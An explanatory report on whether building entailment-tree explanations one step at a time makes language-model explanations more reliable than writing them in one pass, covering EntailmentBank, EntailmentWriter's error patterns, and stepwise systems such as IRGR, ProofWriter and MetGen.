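# Do step-by-step entailment trees make model explanations more reliable than explanations generated in a single pass?

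## What is an entailment tree, and what would make an explanation reliable?

An entailment tree explains the answer to a question by deriving it from facts that a reader can look up. It combines a few facts at a time into new conclusions until it reaches a statement of the answer. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the format for language models. Explanation systems at the time mostly returned a sentence or two of evidence and left the reader to work out how the answer followed. When such an answer was wrong, it was hard to locate the error.

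A model can write a whole tree in one pass or build it one step at a time. Building in steps seems safer, because each inference is small and a checker can reject a bad one before later steps depend on it. Experiments can only partly settle whether it gives more reliable explanations, because people use "reliable" to mean several different things.

### Textual entailment

The entailment in these trees is looser than entailment in formal logic. This looser sense comes from a competition run by the PASCAL research network, in which programs had to decide whether one short text followed from another. According to PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005), a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text. So "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" entails "Peugeot manufactures cars", although the sentence never mentions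 what Peugeot makes. The organisers also accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. For example, one text described a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal. They counted "the cardinal died in 1993" as entailed, though they granted that he could in theory have died of his wounds the year after.

For question answering, the organisers combined a question and a proposed answer into a single statement. For example, "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and its proposed answer became "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". The task was to decide whether a given text supported that statement. Researchers working on entailment trees also combine the question and answer this way. They still call the resulting statement the hypothesis, and they place it at the root of the tree.

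*Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, shows that logical implication is both too broad and too narrow to define textual entailment. A contradiction logically implies every statement, so a text that contradicts itself about the capital of New York would "entail" that El Paso is the capital of Texas. But "there are Algerians in Paris" does not logically imply that there are Algerians in France, because the borders could have been different, yet any ordinary reader makes the inference.

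They also object to the usual wording, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* gives as "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". Suppose a text says that John has one of the million tickets in a raffle. He most likely lost, but the text does not entail that he did. They therefore drop the reference to likelihood and ask whether a typical reader would have good reason to infer the hypothesis outright. This matters more for a tree than for a single inference, because someone who accepted the raffle step could repeat it for every ticket and conclude that nobody won. Even small doubts accumulate over several steps. If each of four steps independently has a 95% chance of holding, the whole chain holds only about 81% of the time.

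Korman and colleagues also point out that textual entailment is not transitive. A mathematical proof may have a hundred steps, each obvious from the one before, but no ordinary reader could go straight from the axioms to the theorem. The axioms therefore do not textually entail the theorem, even though each step textually entails the next. This is a reason for entailment trees to show intermediate conclusions, since a reader who sees only the starting facts and the answer may be unable to tell whether the facts support the answer.

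Most early entailment datasets paired one text with one hypothesis. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier, 2017) defined a version of the task in which the reader has to draw on several independently written sentences about the same scene. The steps in an entailment tree are similar, in that two or more sentences jointly support a conclusion.

### One tree in full

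*Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which three facts are available to support the hypothesis that notebook paper can be recycled many times.

```
notebook paper can be recycled many times          hypothesis
├── notebook paper is recyclable                   intermediate conclusion
│   ├── paper is recyclable                        leaf
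│   └── notebook paper is a kind of paper          leaf
└── recyclable means a material can be
    recycled / reused many times                   leaf
```

The tree has two steps. The first combines "paper is recyclable" and "notebook paper is a kind of paper" to conclude "notebook paper is recyclable", which the model has to write because it was not among the supplied facts. The second combines that conclusion with the meaning of "recyclable" to reach the hypothesis.

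Ribeiro and colleagues write a tree as a tuple T = (h, L, E, S), where h is the hypothesis, L the set of leaves, E the set of intermediate conclusions and S the list of steps. Here L has three members, E has one, and S contains l₁ ∧ l₂ ⇒ e₁ followed by e₁ ∧ l₃ ⇒ h. The tree is valid if every node above the leaves follows from the nodes immediately below it. Much of the appeal is that this condition is local. Anyone can check a step without looking at the rest of the tree, and anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to point to the leaf or step they reject.

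### Other kinds of explanation

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of written explanations and sorts them into highlights, free text and structured explanations. A highlight is a part of the input that supports the answer. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for this kind of explanation, calls highlights "rationales". For the notebook-paper question, a highlight might be the single sentence "paper is recyclable". A highlight is useful because it comes from a source, but the reader has to supply the rest of the argument.

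A free-text explanation can use any words. In one example from the review, a race dog is running on a track, and the claim is that the dog is running around his yard. The explanation of why these conflict is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", which no highlight could contain because neither sentence says it. Free text is usually easier to read than a highlight but harder to check, because its form does not separate the facts it starts from and the inferences it draws.

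A chain of thought is also free text, but the model writes it before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make large models write out intermediate steps, and that this improved their results on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Because the text comes first, it can influence the answer, unlike an explanation added afterwards.

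Entailment trees are a type of structured explanation. Earlier work on structured explanations collected sets of supporting facts. WorldTree, a collection of explanations for school science questions, links facts that share words. An entailment tree must also show which facts combine and what sentence results, which WorldTree leaves out.

### EntailmentBank

Dalvi and colleagues built a dataset called EntailmentBank to train and test models on the task. They took multiple-choice questions and their correct answers from ARC, a collection of grade-school science exams, and most of the facts from WorldTree. Three trained annotators, graduate and undergraduate students, wrote the trees. For each question, a retrieval program gave the annotators a ranked pool of possibly relevant facts. The annotators sorted the useful ones on a worksheet, then worked upwards from the leaves, writing each intermediate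 conclusion themselves. They could also add missing facts. A different annotator then reviewed the individual steps.

Under the guidelines, annotators were to write steps that a person would typically infer, with a single inference in each, and to include, informally, everything a young child would need to know to answer the question. This is stricter than ordinary textual entailment, where readers can assume that Paris is in France. Here, that fact should appear as a leaf in the tree.

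Each tree took about 20 minutes to build, and the whole dataset took about 600 paid hours. The dataset covers 1,840 of the 7,787 questions in ARC and contains 5,881 steps. The average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps. (The paper's introduction gives 6.6 and 2.7, apparently from an earlier count, but 5,881 divided by 1,840 is 3.2.) Half of the trees have only one or two steps, like the notebook-paper tree, and the rest have between 3 and 17. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from the training set and found several kinds of inference. Some steps swap one term for another, for example turning a rule about reflective objects into one about mirrors. About a third apply a rule specific to the subject.

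The dataset has three tasks. In each, the model receives the hypothesis, the question and the correct answer, and must produce a tree. The tasks differ in which facts they supply.

- In Task 1 the model gets exactly the leaves of the annotators' tree, known as the gold tree, and only has to arrange them and write the intermediate conclusions.
- Task 2 adds 15 to 20 distractors, facts that the gold tree does not use.
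- In Task 3 the model gets no selection at all and has to find its leaves in a corpus of around 11,000 facts.

Some gold trees in Task 3 also need facts specific to the question, such as "a ball rolls down a hill". These facts are not in the corpus, so the model must infer them from the question. Because scoring compares a model's tree with the gold tree, Dalvi and colleagues removed corpus sentences that were very similar to the gold leaves, to make a different but equally good tree less likely.

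The input for these tasks includes the correct answer, so a model that does well can justify an answer it was given. The scores don't measure whether it would have found the answer itself, or how.

### Single-pass and stepwise generation

In single-pass generation, the model produces the whole explanation in one output. For example, given the hypothesis and the three facts about paper, EntailmentWriter, the first model trained on EntailmentBank, writes both steps as one string. In stepwise generation, each call to the model produces one step. The system of Ribeiro and colleagues first returns only "notebook paper is recyclable". The next input replaces the two facts already used with this conclusion, and the second call combines it with the meaning of "recyclable" to reach the hypothesis. Either procedure can produce a tree. A chain of thought shows its steps but is normally generated in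 a single pass, since nothing outside the model chooses or checks one step before the model writes the next.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

People may call an explanation reliable because its steps are valid, because its premises are true and come from an identifiable source, because it shows how the model actually reached its answer, or because it helps a reader decide whether to believe the answer. An explanation can easily have some of these properties without the others.

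A step is valid if its conclusion follows from its stated premises and does more than repeat one of them. The premises need not be true. *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) presents a dataset built around this distinction, partly from EntailmentBank. If a magnet can pick up wooden objects, and a pencil is made of wood, then a magnet can pick up pencils. This step is valid, although its first premise is false. A step can also be invalid when its premises and conclusion are all true. Armour is made of metal and metal conducts heat, but it doesn't follow that armour conducts electricity, because neither premise mentions electricity.

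Of the 3,000 steps in Clark and colleagues' dataset, 609 are valid but involve at least one false statement, and 541 are invalid though every statement in them is true. Models often mistake the second kind for valid steps. When every statement was true, GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, correctly judged 92.1% of the valid steps but only 42.1% of the invalid ones. It tended to accept a step because it judged the statements in it to be true. These are 2023 models, but people reading an explanation can presumably make the same mistake. Clark and colleagues also concede that sensible people will sometimes disagree about what counts as a reasonable inference.

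In the second sense, an explanation is reliable if it is grounded, meaning that all its leaves come from identified sources. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish groundedness from validity using the sentence "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the source gives 1955, the sentence is ungrounded. If earlier steps have established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, it is also an invalid inference. A checker could detect either error.

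A grounded premise can still be false, because sources contain mistakes. An illustrative table in *BaRDa* marks "copper is magnetic" as a true fact and uses it to derive that a penny is magnetic, but for everyday purposes copper is not magnetic. A tree built on that entry would have a valid step and a traceable leaf, but its conclusion would rest on a falsehood. A model can also make up a leaf that happens to be true, which leaves the reader with no source to check it against.

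The third meaning is faithfulness. This report uses the definition Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that many authors instead use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the source text.

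Suppose a model picks "notebook paper can be recycled many times" because the correct option in its training questions was usually the longest one. A second model then receives the answer and writes the tree above. Every step is valid and every leaf is true, but the tree has nothing to do with why the first model chose that answer. The longest option may be wrong on the next question, so a reader who trusted the first model because of the tree would be misled about how it will perform.

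An explanation can also be faithful but invalid. If a model infers that armour conducts electricity from the fact that metal conducts heat, a faithful explanation will contain that invalid step. A correct answer does little to rule out such steps. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which invalid reasoning with a correct final answer reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics problems. For reasons like this, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) that evaluators should measure validity and faithfulness separately, alongside answer accuracy.

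Writing the reasoning down before the answer does not guarantee faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to produce long chains of thought were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers have tested faithfulness by cutting chains of thought short or planting mistakes in them.

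An experiment can show that explanations improve people's judgements of a model's answers without showing that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by marking words in the input as important. It marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking explanations accompany correct answers, yet the marked words played no part in the model's decision. Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can also do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible explanation may be the worst kind to have if it does not reflect that reasoning.

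A valid, well-sourced tree may also be of little use to the person reading it. Dalvi and colleagues evaluate whether the derivation is correct and deliberately leave open which parts of it to show a user. How much detail is useful depends on the user. Korman and colleagues note that a chemist can go directly from "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" to the same statement about FeSO₄·7H₂O, while most people would need another premise. EntailmentBank tends to spell things out because it has a young child in mind. Its annotators treated "a part of something is present in that something" as a necessary premise, while Lee and Hockenmaier mention a later dataset that marks the same fact as unnecessary. Such premises make a step easier to check, but a tree with many of them is tedious for an adult to read.

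## How does a model write an explanation in a single pass, and how does it go wrong?

Dalvi and colleagues built their single-pass model, EntailmentWriter, on T5, a language model that takes text as input and returns text. The tree therefore needs a written notation.

Each fact in the input gets a label (sent1, sent2 and so on), and the hypothesis gets the label hypot. In the output, the model refers to facts by label, joins premises with "&" and writes "->" for "entails". Intermediate conclusions get the labels int1, int2 and so on. Because these are new sentences, the model writes out their wording after the label. For the notebook-paper tree, the input would look roughly like this, together with the original question and answer:

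```
hypot: notebook paper can be recycled many times
sent1: paper is recyclable
sent2: notebook paper is a kind of paper
sent3: recyclable means a material can be recycled / reused many times
```

The correct output would be:

```
sent1 & sent2 -> int1: notebook paper is recyclable; int1 & sent3 -> hypot
```

T5 generates its output from left to right, a word or part of a word at a time. When it writes int1, it has already named sent1 and sent2 as the premises, but it can still use the rest of its input, including sent3 and the hypothesis. Nothing checks int1 before the next step uses it.

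### How often the trees match

On Task 1, where the model gets exactly the right facts, 35.3% of the trees from the largest EntailmentWriter (11 billion parameters) matched the gold tree in leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions (the Overall AllCorrect score). The score was 25.6% on Task 2, which adds distractors, and 2.9% on Task 3, where the facts must come from the full corpus. These scores underestimate how many trees are valid, because a valid tree can differ from the gold tree.

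The Task 3 score is low partly because the model doesn't receive all the facts it needs. The corpus is too long for T5's input, so a separate program first retrieves 25 sentences. On average, these included only 66.1% of the facts in the gold tree. But even on Task 1, where the model had the right facts, only 38.2% of its trees had all the right steps. A larger model helped little on this task. A version with 737 million parameters scored 33.5% overall, less than two points below the version with 11 billion.

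Scores also fell sharply as trees got longer. On Task 2, the results by length were:

| Steps in gold tree | Questions | All leaves right | Whole tree matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 87.4% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 58.3% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 52 | 32.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 38 | 31.6% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 28 | 32.1% | 0% |
| 6 or more | 51 | 5.9% | 0% |

These percentages correspond to 87 matching trees out of 340, and 69 of the 87 had only one step. A one-step tree has no intermediate conclusions, because its only conclusion is the hypothesis, which the model is given. So in most of its successes, the model only had to pick the right facts.

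The drop from one step to two is also larger than accumulating errors would explain. If the model had a 79.3% chance of getting each step right, it would get about 63% of two-step trees right, not 17.9%. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring, since there are more valid ways to arrange a longer tree. But the model also chose the wrong leaves more often on longer trees, and the arrangement has little effect on the leaf score.

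### What goes wrong in the steps

To see why trees failed, Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 randomly sampled steps from trees that did not match the gold trees. They judged 30% of these steps correct and another 13% nearly correct. Among the faulty steps, 47% had a conclusion that did not follow from the premises and 41% merely repeated a premise. In the other 12%, the conclusion was correct but differed from the gold tree or was irrelevant to the hypothesis.

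This sample leaves out all the trees that matched, so it makes the model look worse than it is. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, judged another 100 EntailmentWriter steps, apparently without that restriction, and still found only 43% valid.

In an example of repetition from Yang and colleagues, the hypothesis was that planting trees prevents soil from washing away. The model had two suitable premises, that planting trees increases the number of trees in an environment and that tree roots reduce soil erosion. It should have concluded that planting trees reduces erosion, but it restated the first premise instead. Dalvi and colleagues think the model learned this from its training data, where intermediate conclusions often share most of their words with a premise. In the notebook-paper tree, "notebook paper is recyclable" is only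 one word longer than "paper is recyclable", so a model that copied the premise would get nearly every word right but leave out the inference.

For conclusions that do not follow, Dalvi and colleagues propose a different cause. They think the model uses facts that are somewhere in its input but that the step does not cite. Suppose EntailmentWriter had written this about notebook paper:

```
sent2 & sent3 -> int1: notebook paper is recyclable
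```

The conclusion is true, and the input supports it. But the model cites only a definition of "recyclable" and the premise that notebook paper is a kind of paper. Neither includes the fact that paper is recyclable, which the model may have taken from sent1 without citing it.

A reader should be able to check each step from its own premises, but can't check this one. Adding sent1 would repair the step, so one could see the mistake as a citation error. It is easy to miss because the conclusion is true, and a reader who already knows that paper is recyclable may supply the missing premise without noticing. Dalvi and colleagues suggested having the model generate one step at a time, which they thought might be an easier task.

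They also looked at 50 whole trees that did not match. In about half, the leaves were wrong or incomplete. For example, one tree had to show that mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide because it helps them find food. The model left out the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, so the tree could not establish that animals are food for them. About a quarter of the 50 trees were valid despite not matching.

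In roughly another fifth, the model chose the right leaves but combined them badly. One tree was meant to support the correct answer that a person cannot see someone in a dark room. The model combined the premises that someone is in a dark room and that someone else is looking in, and concluded that the person outside can see the one inside. In the few remaining trees, the model either wrote conclusions it never used or built the right structure with a wrong intermediate conclusion.

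### Copying from the hypothesis

The model can also copy from the hypothesis, which is part of its input. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the hypothesis is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The premises are that a new moon is a phase of the moon, and that a moon phase occurs 28 days after the last time it occurred. It follows that the next new moon will occur 28 days after the last one. But EntailmentWriter concluded that "the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2", even though neither premise mentions June.

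Yang and colleagues attribute "June" to the hypothesis. The hypothesis does not contain June 2, but that date is 28 days before June 30. The model may have taken the date from the exam question, which was also part of its input, in which case adding the date as a leaf would fix the step. Or it may have worked backwards from the answer, which would make the argument circular, because it would assume that the new moon falls on June 30 in order to show it.

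Sometimes the copying is more blatant. In one of the 50 trees that Dalvi and colleagues examined, the model wrote the hypothesis as an intermediate conclusion, then derived it again in the last step.

EntailmentBank may encourage this. All its hypotheses are correct answers with valid trees, so during training the model never sees a hypothesis that the facts fail to support, and the hypothesis is always a good guide to what the conclusions should be. Yang and colleagues tested whether a model's scores for its own trees could distinguish properly supported hypotheses from hypotheses paired with facts from unrelated questions. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, EntailmentWriter scored 53 with Task 1 inputs and 65 with Task 2 inputs. It had not been trained for this test, but the result suggests that its confidence in a tree is weak evidence that the facts support the answer.

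Yang and colleagues note that models that generate one step at a time also make the mistake of copying from the hypothesis when they can see it.

### Free-text explanations from prompted models

EntailmentWriter was trained on 1,313 trees. In 2022, Yang and colleagues instead put seven example trees in the prompts of two much larger OpenAI models, GPT-3 and Codex, and had them write whole trees in one pass. On the Task 2 development questions, 12.3% of GPT-3's trees and 14.4% of Codex's matched the gold tree, compared with 32.1% for EntailmentWriter. Seven examples may have been too few to teach the annotators' conventions, so these scores could understate how well the two models reasoned.

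Most people who prompt a model for an explanation want ordinary prose. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested prose explanations from OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. They checked whether each explanation was factual, meaning grounded in the supplied text, and whether it was consistent, meaning that the model's answer followed from it.

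Explanations could be factually wrong or inconsistent with the model's answer. One question asked how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. InstructGPT correctly identified the manga but said it has 64 chapters, the number the text gives for a different title. The explanation was consistent with its answer of 64, but the correct number was 24. On another question, InstructGPT correctly reported that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older, which contradicts those dates.

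Ye and Durrett also made up simple puzzles whose explanations a program could check. A puzzle might state that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, among other facts, and ask who hangs out with a student. When InstructGPT explained before answering, 72.8% of its explanations were factual, meaning true to the text, and 64.8% were consistent, meaning they implied its answer. When it answered first, only 51.6% were factual but 95.2% were consistent. The other three models also gave more consistent but less factual explanations when they answered first. The new-moon step looks like a similar failure, since EntailmentWriter also had the answer before it began. But on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, InstructGPT's explanations were both more factual and more consistent when it explained first.

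A bad explanation could still be a useful sign that the answer was wrong. On the puzzles, Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers in order and rejected any whose explanation was not factual. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

### Error rates in newer models

Text-davinci-002 was already much better than InstructGPT on the puzzles, and today's models are far stronger than either. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) report the closest recent equivalent of these measurements in *GRACE*. They gave ten models a question and a supporting text and had each write its reasoning in a single pass. Human annotators then labelled 2,044 steps from 437 of the outputs. A step passed if everything in it was stated in the text or followed from it.

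On questions that require linking facts from several Wikipedia passages, 44% and 49% of steps failed in the two datasets. On logic questions about one short passage, the rates were 29% and 31%. The most common fault on the Wikipedia questions was a claim that nothing in the text supported. On the logic questions, models most often misread the argument or drew conclusions that were too strong. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest failure rate, at 16.1%, compared with 30.8% for Gemini-3-Flash and 58.1% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

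These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Pham and colleagues picked outputs on which three AI judges had disagreed. But their test was more lenient than an entailment tree would be, because annotators compared each step with the whole text and could pass a step that relied on an uncited fact. A correct answer was little assurance that the reasoning was sound, since 49.5% of the outputs with at least one bad step still reached the right answer.

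*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how many correct answers to science and mathematics problems used a shortcut, such as guessing or numerical search, instead of the derivation the problem called for. The share ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across models, with 11.0% for Kimi-K3 and 21.0% for GPT-5.5. It was 2.2% on common problems and 37.4% on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

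Some of these shortcuts still produce a valid explanation. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tried the primes nearby and found six that worked. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model avoided the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so multiplying the six primes proves the answer. The figures are therefore better evidence about how models solve problems than about how often their explanations are invalid.

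In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,860 steps from mathematical proofs written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly on olympiad-level problems. The experts marked 42% of the steps incorrect. They also counted every step that depended on an earlier mistake as wrong, so one early error could make much of a proof count as incorrect. Newer models have since replaced all three.

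A high error rate matters less if the model corrects its mistakes. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps in 1,260 pieces of model reasoning depend on one another, and found that models trained to reason at length often do correct themselves. In the reasoning models studied, most erroneous steps played no part in deriving the final answer. The models checked a recent step about 19 times per output on average, and often fixed errors before they spread. EntailmentWriter cannot correct a step, because its notation has no way to withdraw one. But long reasoning is hard to use as an explanation. One model averaged about 456 statements per competition problem, and a reader would have to work out which of them the answer depended on.

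Some errors seem to come from the context in which a model writes a step, since the same model gets the step right when it sees it separately. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes models that state a false fact in the middle of their reasoning but give the correct one when asked about it separately. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a simple formal language so that a program could check every step. Models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the same inference in isolation. For errors like these, checking each step separately could help even if the model that checks is no better than the one that wrote the step.

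## How does a model build a tree one step at a time?

Stepwise systems all run some version of the same loop. The system starts with a hypothesis and a set of facts. It chooses a few facts to combine, writes the conclusion they support, and adds that conclusion to the set. It repeats this until it reaches the hypothesis or hits a limit on the number of steps. The system records which sentences it used for each conclusion, so a program can assemble the tree at the end by tracing back from the hypothesis.

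In some systems, one model chooses the premises and writes the conclusion in the same output. Others use a separate model for each job, which makes it possible to withhold information from the model that writes the conclusion.

### The notebook-paper tree in two calls

Ribeiro and colleagues call their system IRGR (Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner). Their appendix shows the two calls that produce the notebook-paper tree, where sent1 is the definition of "recyclable", sent2 is "paper is recyclable" and sent3 is "notebook paper is a kind of paper".

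| | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis in the input | yes | yes |
| Facts in the input | sent1, sent2, sent3 | sent1 |
| Earlier steps in the input | none | sent2 & sent3 -> int1: notebook paper is recyclable |
| Output | sent2 & sent3 -> int1: notebook paper is recyclable | int1 & sent1 -> hypothesis |

The second input still has the labels sent2 and sent3, but no longer their text, which keeps it short.

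The model ends the tree by writing the label "hypothesis" after the arrow instead of writing out a conclusion. Nothing in the loop checks that int1 and sent1 are enough to support the hypothesis. The model could have written "sent2 & sent3 -> hypothesis" in the first call, and the tree would have ended without sent1. *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues, 2022) points out that EntailmentWriter can end the tree too early in this way. The paper's system, SCSearch, has to write a conclusion at every step, and a separate model checks whether that conclusion entails the hypothesis.

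### ProofWriter and its descendants

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) trained T5 on logic puzzles in simple English. Each puzzle gives facts such as "Charlie is blue" and rules such as "If someone is blue then they are kind", and the model must decide whether another statement is true. One version of the model writes the whole proof at once, and Dalvi and colleagues based EntailmentWriter on it. The other version builds the proof one step at a time.

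In each call, the iterative version receives all the facts and rules and a request for one single-step inference, but not the statement being tested. One example input has 27 sentences about a cow, a dog and a bald eagle. The model outputs "The cow is rough", citing the fact that the cow likes the bald eagle and the rule that anything that likes the bald eagle is rough. The program adds "The cow is rough" to the puzzle as sentence 28 and runs the model again. If a later step cites sentence 28, the program already has its proof. When the model finds nothing more to infer, it outputs "None", and the program looks for the statement being tested among everything the model has derived.

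To train this model, Tafjord and colleagues split each solved puzzle into several training examples. A puzzle that implies three new facts gives four examples. The first has the original puzzle as its input and one new fact as its output. The second adds that fact to the input and has another new fact as its output, and the third continues the same way. In the fourth, all three new facts are in the input and the correct output is "None". The order of the facts is random, except that a fact has to come after any others it depends on, so each example needs only one application of a rule.

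Tafjord and colleagues call this procedure "inefficient and unguided" because the model derives everything it can before anyone looks for the answer. This is practical for their puzzles, since even those in the hardest set imply only about ten new facts on average, and never more than 21. The number of conclusions that follow from school science facts has no such limit. A set of 25 sentences contains 300 pairs, many pairs support more than one conclusion, and each new conclusion can pair with every sentence already there.

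In *METGEN*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adapted the iterative method to entailment trees as a baseline for their own system. The baseline, EntailmentWriter-Iter, writes one step per call in EntailmentWriter's notation. Like EntailmentWriter, it is given the hypothesis, so it can choose steps that lead towards it instead of deriving everything it can.

A tree does not fix a single order of steps, which complicates training. If the last step combines int1 and int2, and each of these comes from its own pair of leaves, a model could write either one first. Yang and colleagues, who trained a similar stepwise model, turned every step of a gold tree into a training example. The input for each example contained all the conclusions that the step depends on, but not the step's own conclusion or anything above it in the tree. They included conclusions from other branches at random, so the model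 learned to write int2 both with and without int1 in its input. The model could still produce malformed steps, such as one that cites int2 before it has been derived, but simple rules were enough to discard them.

### IRGR: new facts for every step

When the facts must come from the full corpus, EntailmentWriter retrieves them all at once, before it writes anything. It searches for sentences relevant to the question and answer, but facts low in a tree may have little in common with either. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the hypothesis is that an astronaut requires the oxygen in a spacesuit backpack to breathe. The tree needs the fact that a human is a kind of animal, which shares no important word with the hypothesis. When they tested a single round of retrieval, the gold leaves it missed averaged 3.0 edges from the root, compared with 2.3 for those it found.

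IRGR therefore searches the corpus again before each step. Two equations define round t:

```
L_t = retriever(h, s_{t-1})
s_t = generator(h, L_t, S_{1:t-1})
```

In the first equation, the retriever takes the hypothesis h and the previous step s_{t-1} and returns a set of facts L_t. In the second, the generator takes the hypothesis, those facts and all earlier steps S_{1:t-1} and writes the next step s_t. This process repeats until a step's conclusion is the hypothesis.

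If the notebook-paper facts had to come from the corpus, the second search query would include "notebook paper is recyclable". That should make a definition of "recyclable" easier to find than searching with the hypothesis alone, which uses the word "recycled" instead. But the retriever uses the previous step's conclusion whether or not it is valid, so a bad conclusion can also lead to bad facts in the next round.

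The retriever converts each fact in the corpus into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also converts the query, which combines the hypothesis and the previous step, into a vector, then ranks the facts by the inner product of each fact's vector with the query's. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the retriever to give the highest scores to leaves that belong to the step in the query, slightly lower scores to other leaves of the same gold tree, and the lowest scores to unrelated facts.

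The first round has no previous step to search with, so the retriever finds the first 15 facts using the hypothesis alone. It then adds each fact it finds to the query for the next one. This relies on the assumption that facts far from the root resemble one another more than they resemble the hypothesis. For example, a fact about animals and oxygen might lead the search to the fact that humans are animals.

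### MetGen: modules and a controller

In MetGen, Hong and colleagues' system, modules write sentences, and a controller selects what the modules work on and which results to keep. Each module performs one type of inference. Dalvi and colleagues had found six types in a sample of EntailmentBank steps, and Hong and colleagues use three broad ones that they say cover over 90% of the steps.

| Module | Pattern | Example |
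|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Every X has property P, and a is an X, so a has P. | Paper is recyclable, and notebook paper is a kind of paper, so notebook paper is recyclable. |
| Conjunction | x has P, and x has Q, so x has both. | Chemical splashes can harm the eyes, and they sometimes happen during experiments, so splashes during experiments can harm the eyes. |
| If-then | If x has P then x has Q, and x has P, so x has Q. | If one thing requires another, the other is important to it. Star formation requires nuclear fusion, so fusion is important to star formation. |

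The modules are T5 models that first learned these patterns from Wikipedia. A program searched for sentences with a suitable grammatical form and split each one into two premises and a conclusion. For example, it split a sentence about how slime molds like *Physarum polycephalum* are useful for studying a certain process inside cells. The premises were that *Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mold and that slime molds are useful for studying the process, and the conclusion was that *Physarum polycephalum* is useful for studying it. Another model reworded the premises. Hong and colleagues then trained the modules further on steps from EntailmentBank. Every module works with exactly two premises, so a gold step with three has to become two smaller steps.

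#### Forward and backward moves

Each type of module has a forward and a backward version. A forward module receives two facts and writes a conclusion, as in all the examples so far. A backward module receives the hypothesis and one fact, and writes the other premise the step needs. Given the notebook-paper hypothesis and the definition of "recyclable", it should write "notebook paper is recyclable". The system then tries to prove this sentence from the two remaining facts. The finished tree is the same as before, although the system found its last step first.

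Working backwards narrows the search. With 25 facts, a forward module has 300 pairs to combine, but there are only 25 ways to pair the hypothesis with a fact. However, the sentence a backward module writes would be useful only if it were true, and the facts may turn out not to support it.

#### The search

The controller works with states. A state consists of a target and the facts currently available to prove it. When the input includes distractors, the search goes as follows:

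1. The controller scores how useful each fact looks for proving the hypothesis, and drops those with a score below 0.001.
2. It scores the possible steps, which are all pairs of facts (for forward moves) and all pairings of the target with a fact (for backward moves). It keeps the top 10%.
3. Each of these steps goes through all three modules for its direction, and every sentence they write creates a new state.
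4. The controller scores the new states and keeps the ten best.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to five rounds, and the system then builds its tree from the state that leads to the highest score.

The score for a state R has two parts:

```
score(R) = λ × (average score of its facts) + (1 − λ) × (score of R as a whole)
```

The first part favours states with few distractors. The second comes from a network that takes the target and all the facts together as input. The controller learns the weight λ between the two parts during training.

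Keeping ten states lets the system recover from a poor choice, since a state that looked second-best in one round can still turn out to be the best later. A model like IRGR's generator can't undo a step once it has written it. Hong and colleagues also tested MetGen without its controller, instead ranking states by how similar their facts were to the target. This version built far fewer correct trees when there were distractors.

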